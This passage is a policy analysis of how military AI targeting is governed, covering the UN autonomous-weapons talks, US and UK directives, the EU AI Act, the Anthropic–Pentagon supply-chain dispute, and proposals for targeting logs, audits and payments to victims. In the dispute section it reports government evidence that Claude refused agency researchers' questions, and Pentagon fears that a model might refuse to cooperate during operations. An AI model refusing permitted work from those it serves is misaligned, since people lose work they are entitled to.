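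Reports conflict on the positions of France and Germany. WGCU lists both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3 lists them, along with Britain, among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Antena 3 also says European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one, so its list is doubtful at least for France and Germany.

The new mandate is a small step forward. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that the United States, Russia, India and Israel blocked negotiations at the 2021 review conference, and that the members agreed only to discuss "possible measures" for ten days the following year. In 2023 the members asked the experts for elements of an instrument, and now they have asked for the instrument itself. Forty countries supported new law in 2021, and Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) puts the number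 at more than 120.

The group must still work by consensus, so Russia can block a binding text in 2028 as it did in 2026. Governments could avoid this by negotiating elsewhere, as they did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, which probably wouldn't include the United States, Israel or Russia, but it might still influence them. The United States, for example, cut its landmine stockpiles over time without ever joining the landmine treaty, although it sent landmines to Ukraine in 2024.

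### What the draft covers

The new talks start from the report that the expert group adopted on 4 September 2026. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, later summarised it for the members. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, requires human control and judgment, proposes ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and covers responsibility and accountability.

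Software that only recommends targets doesn't fit the description of an autonomous weapon, because it can't attack. But the description might cover some systems in which a person approves every target. According to a UN transcript, the chair explained hours before the group adopted the report that a system's capabilities matter, not its designers' intentions. A company might connect a target-generating program to armed drones and add an approval step that the operator can switch off. The combined system could attack by itself, so it would arguably count as an autonomous weapon even while a person approves each strike.

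By the chair's account, the description apparently doesn't cover a weapon sent against one formation that the attackers have "themselves determined". If Maven proposes the formation and an officer accepts it after a glance, it isn't clear who determined the target, and an army could easily say that the officer did.

Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, claimed in the Guardian that negotiators had weakened a provision on human review of targets developed by AI, and that the text applies only in war. The claim about war fits the chair's summary, which tied human control to the law "applicable in armed conflict".

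Negotiators certainly weakened the text as a whole, but there is less public evidence that they weakened the provision on human review. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report didn't reflect all the progress the group had made, but that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

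The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before adoption, records one of the deletions. The chair removed a paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria said this paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things, so it may not be the one Roth meant. Delegates moved the paragraphs on the role of people to an informal session that evening, and the public transcripts don't show what they changed there, so the available record doesn't establish whether Roth is right.

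A binding protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could bind some militias. A 2001 amendment extends the convention to civil wars in member states that accept the amendment, and there it binds every party to the fighting. But Sudan signed the convention in 1981 and appears never to have ratified it, so a protocol probably wouldn't bind the Rapid Support Forces. It wouldn't cover Haiti's task force either if the campaign there is law enforcement. Human Rights Watch's *‘Killer Robots’ Threaten Human Rights During War, Peace* (2025) warned that police and border forces would also use autonomous weapons, and called for a treaty that addresses the dangers in peacetime too.

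Armenia wanted the expert group's report to address the transfer of autonomous weapons and the risk that they end up with someone other than the buyer. This risk matters for a force like the RSF, which got much of its equipment through intermediaries. The revised draft left the issue out, and Armenia asked the group to return to it in future work.

Even without a new protocol, human rights law may already require governments to limit the spread of potentially lethal weapons for unauthorised use. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, argued before the conference that they must do so to protect the right to life, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. But the duty he described concerns weapons, and a government could send a militia a list of targets without sending any weapon.

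### Resolutions and summits

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single country can block its resolutions, but they aren't binding. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 (Belarus, North Korea and Russia), with 15 abstentions.

In 2025, 156 states supported another resolution in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee. It asked the Geneva group to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). In October 2026, the committee approved a resolution in which, according to the ICRC, 163 states called for the negotiation of an instrument. The 2024 figure comes from the full Assembly, so it isn't directly comparable with the two committee votes.

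These resolutions concern autonomous weapons and barely mention paramilitary forces. The preamble to the 2025 United Nations resolution mentions the risk of proliferation to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", but a preamble is not binding.

In December 2024, the Assembly began a separate, broader series of resolutions on military AI in general, including decision support systems. The first resolution affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of such systems, but a government can vote for that without changing how its army builds a target list.

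The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) also cover decision support. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, and about 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed its call to action. China did not endorse the blueprint from the second summit, held in Seoul in 2024. At the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

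The declarations are political promises by governments, so they create no duties for militias or contractors. They can still help an army that wants to write its own rules. But REAIM has been losing support as more armies adopt the software, and the United States, which uses it on the largest scale, didn't sign the latest text.

### Does a weapons review cover software?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol. The United States and Israel have not joined, but the Pentagon has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

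Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision support systems. The argument against including them is that a target list doesn't injure anyone by itself. Armies don't send maps or binoculars for legal review, although soldiers use both to find targets, and a duty to review every such aid would be unmanageable.

The argument for reviewing target-generating software starts from the phrase "means or method of warfare", which is broader than "weapon". A system that scores a whole population and proposes whom to attack changes how an army fights. Reviewing only the bomb would miss the part of the process most likely to put a civilian on the target list.

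The argument for review is stronger when the software identifies the target. Lavender reportedly flags people as suspected militia members, which binoculars can't do. A translation program is closer to the borderline, because an analyst still has to decide what the message shows about a target.

Even if Article 36 applies, a review might not keep flawed software out of use. A lawyer could accept software whose list is 35% wrong on the ground that people will check every name. The review would help more if it set conditions, such as a second source for each target and enough time for analysts to examine each one. The lawyer would also have to decide when an update requires a new review, and updates can come far faster than most legal offices work. In Ukraine, developers retrained Maven's algorithms overnight.

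In September, Türkiye, which hasn't joined the protocol, accepted the expert report's paragraph on legal reviews only on the understanding that each state would follow its existing obligations. On that reading, the paragraph doesn't extend the duty to conduct these reviews to states outside the protocol.

### The exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law and covers software that only makes recommendations. However, Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved. The exclusion would therefore also cover target-generating software that a private contractor used only for an army.

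The exclusion depends on how someone uses the system, so a European police force that bought a program an army uses to map suspects would have to comply with the Act, even though the army would not. The Act forbids police from using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. It also classifies several kinds of police software as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight that are still being phased in.

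A version of ELITE or the Xinjiang platform would face real limits inside the EU, but the EU's AI Act generally covers only systems that are sold there or whose output is used there. Sanctions and export controls would be the main limits on a European company that sold a targeting system only to a militia abroad.

### American and British policy

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the armed forces start using them.

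The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it doesn't appear to cover a program like Maven when the program only puts proposed targets on an officer's map. If developers build the same software into an armed drone to point out targets to an operator, the software becomes part of a "semi-autonomous" weapon. The directive then applies, but such weapons generally don't need the senior review as long as the operator chooses the target.

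No 2026 revision of the directive appears to have become public by November. If the January memo removed the human-judgment requirement, as Human Rights Watch believes, the published directive no longer reflects what the Pentagon requires. Either way, the directive doesn't bind the CIA, or a contractor such as Vectus when it works for Haiti.

The Pentagon's broader ethical principles, adopted in 2020, also apply to software that only recommends targets. They include making AI "traceable" and "governable", but don't set a maximum error rate or a minimum review time.

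By contrast, Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 tells the armed forces to adopt AI faster. It argues that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned systems, which may not do quite what people want. One of its projects is to build AI agents that help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The strategy also tells officials to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services within 180 days, which would leave suppliers little room to set their own restrictions.

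In 2022 Britain's Ministry of Defence said it opposed AI-enabled weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". A 2024 directive, JSP 936, applies to AI across the ministry, including software that recommends targets but isn't part of a weapon. Teams must assess a system's ethical risks and get approval from the right level of management, so a named official has to accept the risks of such a program.

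Britain's JSP 936 suits target generation better than the American directive does, because it doesn't depend on whether the software counts as a weapon. But it is internal policy, so a victim's family can't sue for a breach of it, and ministers can change it without a vote in Parliament. It also doesn't govern a foreign army or militia that receives British intelligence.

### Can suppliers set limits?

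A supplier can refuse to sell target-generating software, or restrict its use by contract. In principle, a contract could forbid an army from using a model to recommend people as targets. But the customer can often find another supplier.

A company's own limits on military AI can be weak. Google withdrew from Maven, but the project continued without it. In 2018 Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, but it dropped those commitments in February 2025.

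Anthropic wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon, but the two disagreed over terms. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Neither exception would by itself stop Claude from helping to propose targets for an officer to approve, so most of the target generation described in this report could have continued even if the Pentagon had accepted both.

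After negotiations broke down, Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Four days later, on 3 March 2026, he formally did so under two laws that let the government exclude suppliers it considers a danger to national security.

The government argued that Claude might be unreliable, and the Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to the government's evidence, as summarised in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible Pentagon operation would violate its terms of use.

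Another argument for the Pentagon's position is that an elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters for how it fights. Officers would also find it hard to plan around restrictions that a supplier might interpret differently once a war had begun.

Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about how the military should use AI. It also said that the law required a finding of malicious intent, which Hegseth never made, and that he had other reasonable options. The obvious one was to buy a different model. A customer that dislikes a product's terms doesn't normally need to stop its other suppliers from using it.

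Courts have split over two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company, calling one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, saying the Pentagon had "ample support" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

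The two courts differed partly because they applied different laws. The Washington judges didn't dispute that the law in the California case requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. The majority held that the law before them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, has no such requirement, though the dissenting judge thought it did. The courts also disagreed on free speech, which the wording of the laws doesn't explain. The California judge found unconstitutional retaliation, a claim the Washington majority rejected.

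The Washington majority also accepted a weaker version of the government's technical argument. The Pentagon had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by a law firm sympathetic to Anthropic. The judges found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Most companies that supply and update an AI model would meet that description, so it does little to distinguish dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones.

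In October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling would let the government punish American companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials backed the request, saying that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and supplied the reasons later, and that the ruling could discourage AI companies from adopting safeguards.

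On 18 November the government urged the full D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The September ruling still stood then, so the Pentagon could keep Anthropic's products out of its contractors' and subcontractors' work for it, despite the company's win in California. Another supplier considering a ban on target recommendations would have to weigh the risk of losing that kind of business.

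Contract terms are even less likely to restrain a paramilitary force. Bulgarian mortar rounds reached the RSF despite a ban on passing them on. Unlike a maker of mortar rounds, a software company may be able to cut off a customer's access, but only if the program runs on servers the company controls or needs regular updates, and only if the company learns who is using it.

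## Can an outsider reconstruct how a target was chosen?

Outsiders can rarely establish how a building got onto a target list, though they can often establish which weapon hit it and whom the strike killed. Only the attacker would have records of the choice, and sometimes nobody has kept any.

### The records an inquiry needs

| Record | What it would answer | How an army can lose it |
|---|---|---|
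| The data behind the listing, with dates | Was the information true and up to date? | Staff correct or overwrite the entry |
| The software version and its settings | Would the same program name this person again? | An update replaces it |
| The score and the threshold | Did the person barely qualify? | The system keeps only the latest score |
| What the reviewer saw, and for how long | Could the reviewer have caught the error? | Nobody saves the screen or the times |
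| Who approved, and on whose advice | Who has to explain the decision? | Officers approve by voice, or delete the chat |

In the earlier example, software listed a pharmacist because fighters kept phoning him about prescriptions. He scored 7.5, and the threshold was 7. A year after his death, his family wins access to the software, but its developers have retrained it twice since he was killed, and the current version scores him at 6.4. Without the old version and the old data, nobody can tell whether the developers fixed the original flaw or his score dropped because his phone has been silent since the strike.

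An investigator who has both the program and the target's file can learn a lot even if she can't follow how the program calculates scores. She can delete the target's calls with fighters from the file and run the program again. If his score drops to 4, below the cutoff for the list, those calls put him on it. This works for a trained random forest because it always gives the same score for the same data.

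A language model may produce different output each time it runs, so the army has to save the original output if an outsider is to know what the analyst read. A second run shows only what the model tends to write, and an explanation generated afterward is new text that may not match whatever produced the first output.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that armies log the model, its version, the prompts, every human intervention and the outcome. It warns that a supplier's update can change which errors a model makes, and that an army that sees only the supplier's documentation may be unable to work out why the model suppressed or changed an output. It therefore recommends that the army own the logs and have the right to keep or restore an old version of the model. The paper is conceptual, so it doesn't show how well its proposals would work in practice.

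Outsiders may not even know which model was used. Most public accounts of the Iran war name Anthropic's Claude, but in June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer swore in a court filing that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven's work. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) reports that the filing linked Grok to strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. An investigator who requested records only from Anthropic might therefore miss Grok's role.

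### What outsiders can find without them

After an American drone destroyed a car in Kabul in August 2021, US Central Command said it was confident that it had hit its target, citing "significant secondary explosions" as a sign that the car had carried explosives. Reporters from the New York Times and the Washington Post studied security camera footage, satellite images, witness accounts and the bomb site, and consulted explosives experts. They found no evidence of such explosions, according to Just Security's *Questions to Investigate U.S. Drone Strike in Kabul*. The reporters could show that the military had probably killed an aid worker, but only the military, through its own review, could explain how its analysts had made the mistake.

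Outsiders faced a similar limit in Jamaame, a town in southern Somalia that American drones attacked on 15 November 2025. The Guardian reconstructed the attack from photographs, videos, witness accounts and X-rays of shrapnel in wounded children. According to elDiarioAR's *Asesinados al volver del colegio*, it found that at least 12 civilians had died, eight of them children. The United States denies that any civilian died. The X-rays are good evidence that metal hit the children, but they can't show whom the operators meant to hit or why.

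Casualty records can be accurate enough to change an official finding. In its report on 2025, the Pentagon acknowledged killing civilians in three incidents in Yemen, all of which Airwars had referred to it. It accepted five deaths from one of these, a strike on a home in Sanaa, where Airwars had first recorded three or four. But Airwars had documented at least 30 incidents in the Yemen campaign, and the report recognised no civilian harm from the Pentagon's declared 2025 strikes in Nigeria or Syria. Zahn (2026) finds in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that the military has not accounted for dozens of that year's victims.

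US Africa Command rejected all 13 allegations that Amnesty International submitted about strikes in Somalia. *U.S. Africa Command Statement on Amnesty International Report* says that the command's assessments use intelligence methods that outsiders don't have, and that Amnesty couldn't visit the sites. Both points are fair, but better intelligence doesn't guarantee a correct count. The Intercept (2019) reported that the command first announced five dead "terrorists" and no civilian deaths near El Buur, then took a year to admit that two civilians had died there.

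### Baxaya, May 2026

On 21 May 2026 a strike hit a cave near Baxaya, in the Golis Mountains of Puntland, where a family was herding goats. It killed a pregnant woman and three of her children, aged 12 to 14, and wounded their father. Puntland had designated the area a safe zone. The Rio Times' *Probe Ties Turkish Missile to Somalia Strike* (2026) summarises the Guardian investigation that made the case public in November.

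Armament Research Services, a firm that identifies weapons, examined photographs of fragments from two missiles. It matched them to the MAM series, small guided bombs made by the Turkish state-owned company Roketsan. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, one of the firm's experts, said the missiles most likely came from a Bayraktar TB2 drone.

Turkey, the UAE and Somalia's federal government all fly Bayraktar drones over Somalia. None of them answered when the Guardian asked who had dropped the bomb. According to Axadle, Turkey has said there is no verified evidence of anyone using its weapons unlawfully in Somalia.

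The UAE is worth investigating, but the evidence doesn't prove that an Emirati drone dropped the bomb. Puntland officials told the Guardian that the United States and the UAE are the only foreign forces striking the nearby Cal Miskaad mountains, and Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counted at least 19 Emirati strikes in support of Puntland's troops in 2025. The officials were talking about a different mountain range, though, and "foreign" doesn't rule out Somalia's own government.

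Amnesty investigated two strikes that killed 23 civilians on a farm in southern Somalia in March 2024. It identified the bombs and drone from photographs of scrap metal, but couldn't establish whether Turkish or Somali forces had been flying the drone.

Investigators can correctly identify who made a weapon and still blame the wrong attacker. In December 2009, American missiles and cluster bombs killed 41 civilians in a Yemeni settlement. According to Axadle, a leaked diplomatic cable later revealed that Yemen's government had agreed to say its own forces had fired the American-made munitions. An accurate analysis of the fragments would have been consistent with that false claim.

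### Why the software leaves no trace

Even if investigators proved that an Emirati drone hit the cave at Baxaya, they wouldn't know why its operator chose the cave, because a bomb leaves the same fragments no matter how the target was found.

The pattern of strikes can hint at how targets were chosen. If an army keeps killing shopkeepers who took calls from fighters, it may be scoring people by their contacts. A bomb on a building that changed its use years ago suggests old data. But an analyst with a paper file can make both mistakes, so neither proves that software chose the target. A fast campaign doesn't prove it either. Airwars found that American and Israeli forces hit 17,000 targets in Iran in 40 days, but Just Security cautions that nobody can say for certain that AI made this pace possible.

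The public has learned about targeting software mostly from insiders, through interviews, leaks and the court filing about Grok, and not at all from weapons experts examining munition fragments.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

Since outsiders can't see the records, much depends on whether the military investigates itself. In August 2022 the Pentagon published a plan to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by September 2025. The plan set up a senior steering committee, a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and a database for standard reports of civilian harm.

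The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in May that the department had not fully met any of the 11 objectives. It counted seven as mostly complete and four as partly complete as of February 2025, but its appendix lists six and five. That month, two senior officials proposed closing the centre or cutting it drastically. The defence secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the programme stopped anyway.

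- The steering committee met seven times between December 2022 and December 2024, and had not met again by September 2025.
- The Army stopped funding the database, which had been on track for its first use on 1 October 2025.
- The centre lost leaders and large numbers of staff, and several commands reassigned their civilian-harm officers.

The programme already had problems before these cuts. Fourteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the committee took until December 2024 to say which offices were responsible for which actions. Officials also refused to let the inspectors watch a committee meeting or use the tool that tracked progress.

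The Pentagon's policy chief replied that the centre still had full-time staff, which he thought was enough to comply with the law governing it, and that he saw no need for a new compliance plan. The inspector general disagreed and listed both recommendations as unresolved. Current and former staff put the cuts to the protection mission at about 90%, according to Salon's *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (2026).

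The Intercept (2026) reported in May that Wes Bryant, formerly the centre's chief of harm assessments, called the inspectors' report a "whitewash". In July he told The Intercept (2026) that the centre had little or no influence on operations and survived mainly so the Pentagon could say it was following the law. Bryant was one of more than 30 people the department pushed out, so he has reason to be angry, but his account fits the inspectors' findings on staff and funding.

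On the day the inspector general's report came out, the commander of the Iran war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The database might have helped, but it would not necessarily have held the targeting software's output, so investigators would still have needed a separate log for that.

### Africa Command stops counting in public

Until April 2025, Africa Command gave estimates of how many people its strikes in Somalia had killed. New America's *AFRICOM Provides Death Tolls for 2025 Strikes* lists official tolls for all 14 strikes the command had declared so far that year, totaling about 76 fighters and no civilians. The command then said it was "temporarily refraining" from publishing estimates while the new administration settled its policy, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes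 In Somalia*. By July 2026, Long War Journal found, some announcements no longer gave even the area of the strike.

The command has cited operational security, and one of its senior officials told Capital FM (2025) that it remained committed to transparency. Security is a good reason to hide an aircraft's base or an informer's identity, but a weak one for withholding the number of dead, weeks later, from the people who buried them.

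Official estimates were often doubtful, but outsiders could test even a wrong one. The date and place matter more, because without them nobody can match a family's account to a declared strike. Africa Command now accepts that it has killed six civilians in Somalia. Airwars has recorded 103 incidents that may have killed up to 170, according to Al Jazeera Arabic's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*.

### Logs, disclosure and audits

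Several American senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and the Senate and House have included some of their ideas in this year's defence bill. According to Oliverio, Joseph Chapa testified at the Lantos hearing in September about auditability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards how a system arrived at a recommendation. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and its protections for civilians.

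Mandatory logs are the most useful proposal, because every other kind of inquiry depends on them. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require documentation and audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses of AI. But Just Security points out that the bills specify little about what the records must contain. An army could therefore comply by keeping the record of a target's approval and deleting the score the system gave it.

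A complete log would expose informers, sensors and the behaviour that triggers a listing if enemy spies obtained it, but an army could keep it on the same network as its existing classified target files. So that no one could alter the log undetected, the army could publish a cryptographic hash of it each day, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. If the army added a random secret to the file before computing the hash, outsiders could not learn anything about the contents from the code.

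Others object that such procedures would slow an army down. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired general David Deptula doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would suit a war with China. That may be a good argument against long reviews before each strike, but it doesn't apply to a log that the software writes automatically. If each target's record took up 100 megabytes, 5,000 targets a day would need 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

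Disclosure would mean telling the public, or at least the victims' families, whether AI contributed to a strike that killed civilians. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the Pentagon had used Maven to identify the school in Minab and whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. An admiral has praised the tools on video, and the Pentagon has told a court how many targets one of them helped to hit, so it is hard to take seriously the objection that answering would reveal American methods.

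Disclosing only that software was used could mislead, since nearly every strike may soon involve some. The disclosure should include the phase at which the software was used and what it proposed. The Senate's defence bill would create a repository for AI failures, but few of the proposals require reports on civilian harm. A record of technical failures would probably leave out a case like Barisha, because the vehicle that Maven reportedly detected was real.

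Outside experts may lack the security clearance needed for an independent audit, and suppliers will want to protect trade secrets. An inspector general or a congressional committee already has people who can read classified files, so secrecy is no reason to refuse them access. Their independence is harder to guarantee. The Pentagon's inspector general lost his job soon after President Trump took office, and Just Security reports concerns about his successor's political independence.

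The House version of the defence bill would at least give auditors clearer rules. It would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force, and to add auditability requirements. The directive would then cover software like Maven, which it now covers only as part of a weapon.

### Error rates and payments

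Publishing error rates would show whether reviewers are right to trust the software. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would allow a waiver for an autonomous weapon only if its error rate was no higher than a human operator's. The Senate's defence bill drops the waiver, which makes the ban stricter but apparently also removes the error-rate test.

The secrecy objection is strongest against publishing error rates by weather and terrain. An enemy that learned the software misses most tanks in snow would move its tanks in snow. An army could give that breakdown to a cleared committee and publish only the overall share of wrong targets, a year late. The public figure would be less informative, but still better than a test result from Maven's early days.

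Payments to victims need the least investigation, because a family's medical bills are the same whoever or whatever chose the target. Abdiqadir Salah, a seven-year-old wounded in Jamaame, waited ten months in Mogadishu for surgery that his mother couldn't afford. Newspaper readers paid for it, according to Axadle's *Guardian readers fund life-changing surgery for Somali boy injured in US airstrike*. The father who survived at Baxaya has received no compensation from Puntland.

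A government that hides its strikes may fear that paying a victim would reveal its responsibility, and armies worry about false claims. Several governments could finance a common fund that pays victims without naming the attacker, and hospital records and witnesses can expose many false claims. The fund would pay the survivor at Baxaya before anyone knows whose drone it was, though he would still have no explanation for the strike.

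### Could these rules reach a militia or a contractor?

The American bills would bind the Pentagon, not Haiti's task force, the Emirati air force or Sudan's RSF. Outside governments would have to work through whoever supplies or licenses the equipment.

Vectus is the easiest case, because the company needs an American licence to export its services to Haiti. As conditions of that licence, the State Department could require it to save drone video, record who chose each target, report civilian casualties, admit auditors and contribute to a fund for victims. The records would go to the State Department, so the gangs would learn nothing from them. These conditions would work only if officials were prepared to cancel the licence, and so far they say they have no oversight of the company's operations.

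Turkey could do something similar for its drones. It says its exports carry guarantees of compliance with international law. If it required buyers to record the use of every bomb by serial number, those guarantees would be much easier to check. Investigators could then trace a fragment to the buyer if enough of the number survived. But an exporter may prefer not to know how its weapons are used, and buyers who object to the requirement can buy from China instead.

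The supplier of target-generating software could keep the logs on its own servers, where a militia or contractor couldn't delete them, and could measure error rates across its customers. American rules on exporting military AI are still unclear, according to Just Security, but the government has shown it can control access to software. In June 2026 it used export rules to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew both models from everyone. Requiring suppliers to keep logs would be a much milder use of that power.

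Most of this would not apply to the RSF. It gets drones through intermediaries, and many of its quadcopters are commercial models that pilots fly by hand, with no target list to log. Investigators would learn more by questioning the Colombians who flew drones for the RSF, since some would know who gave them their targets.
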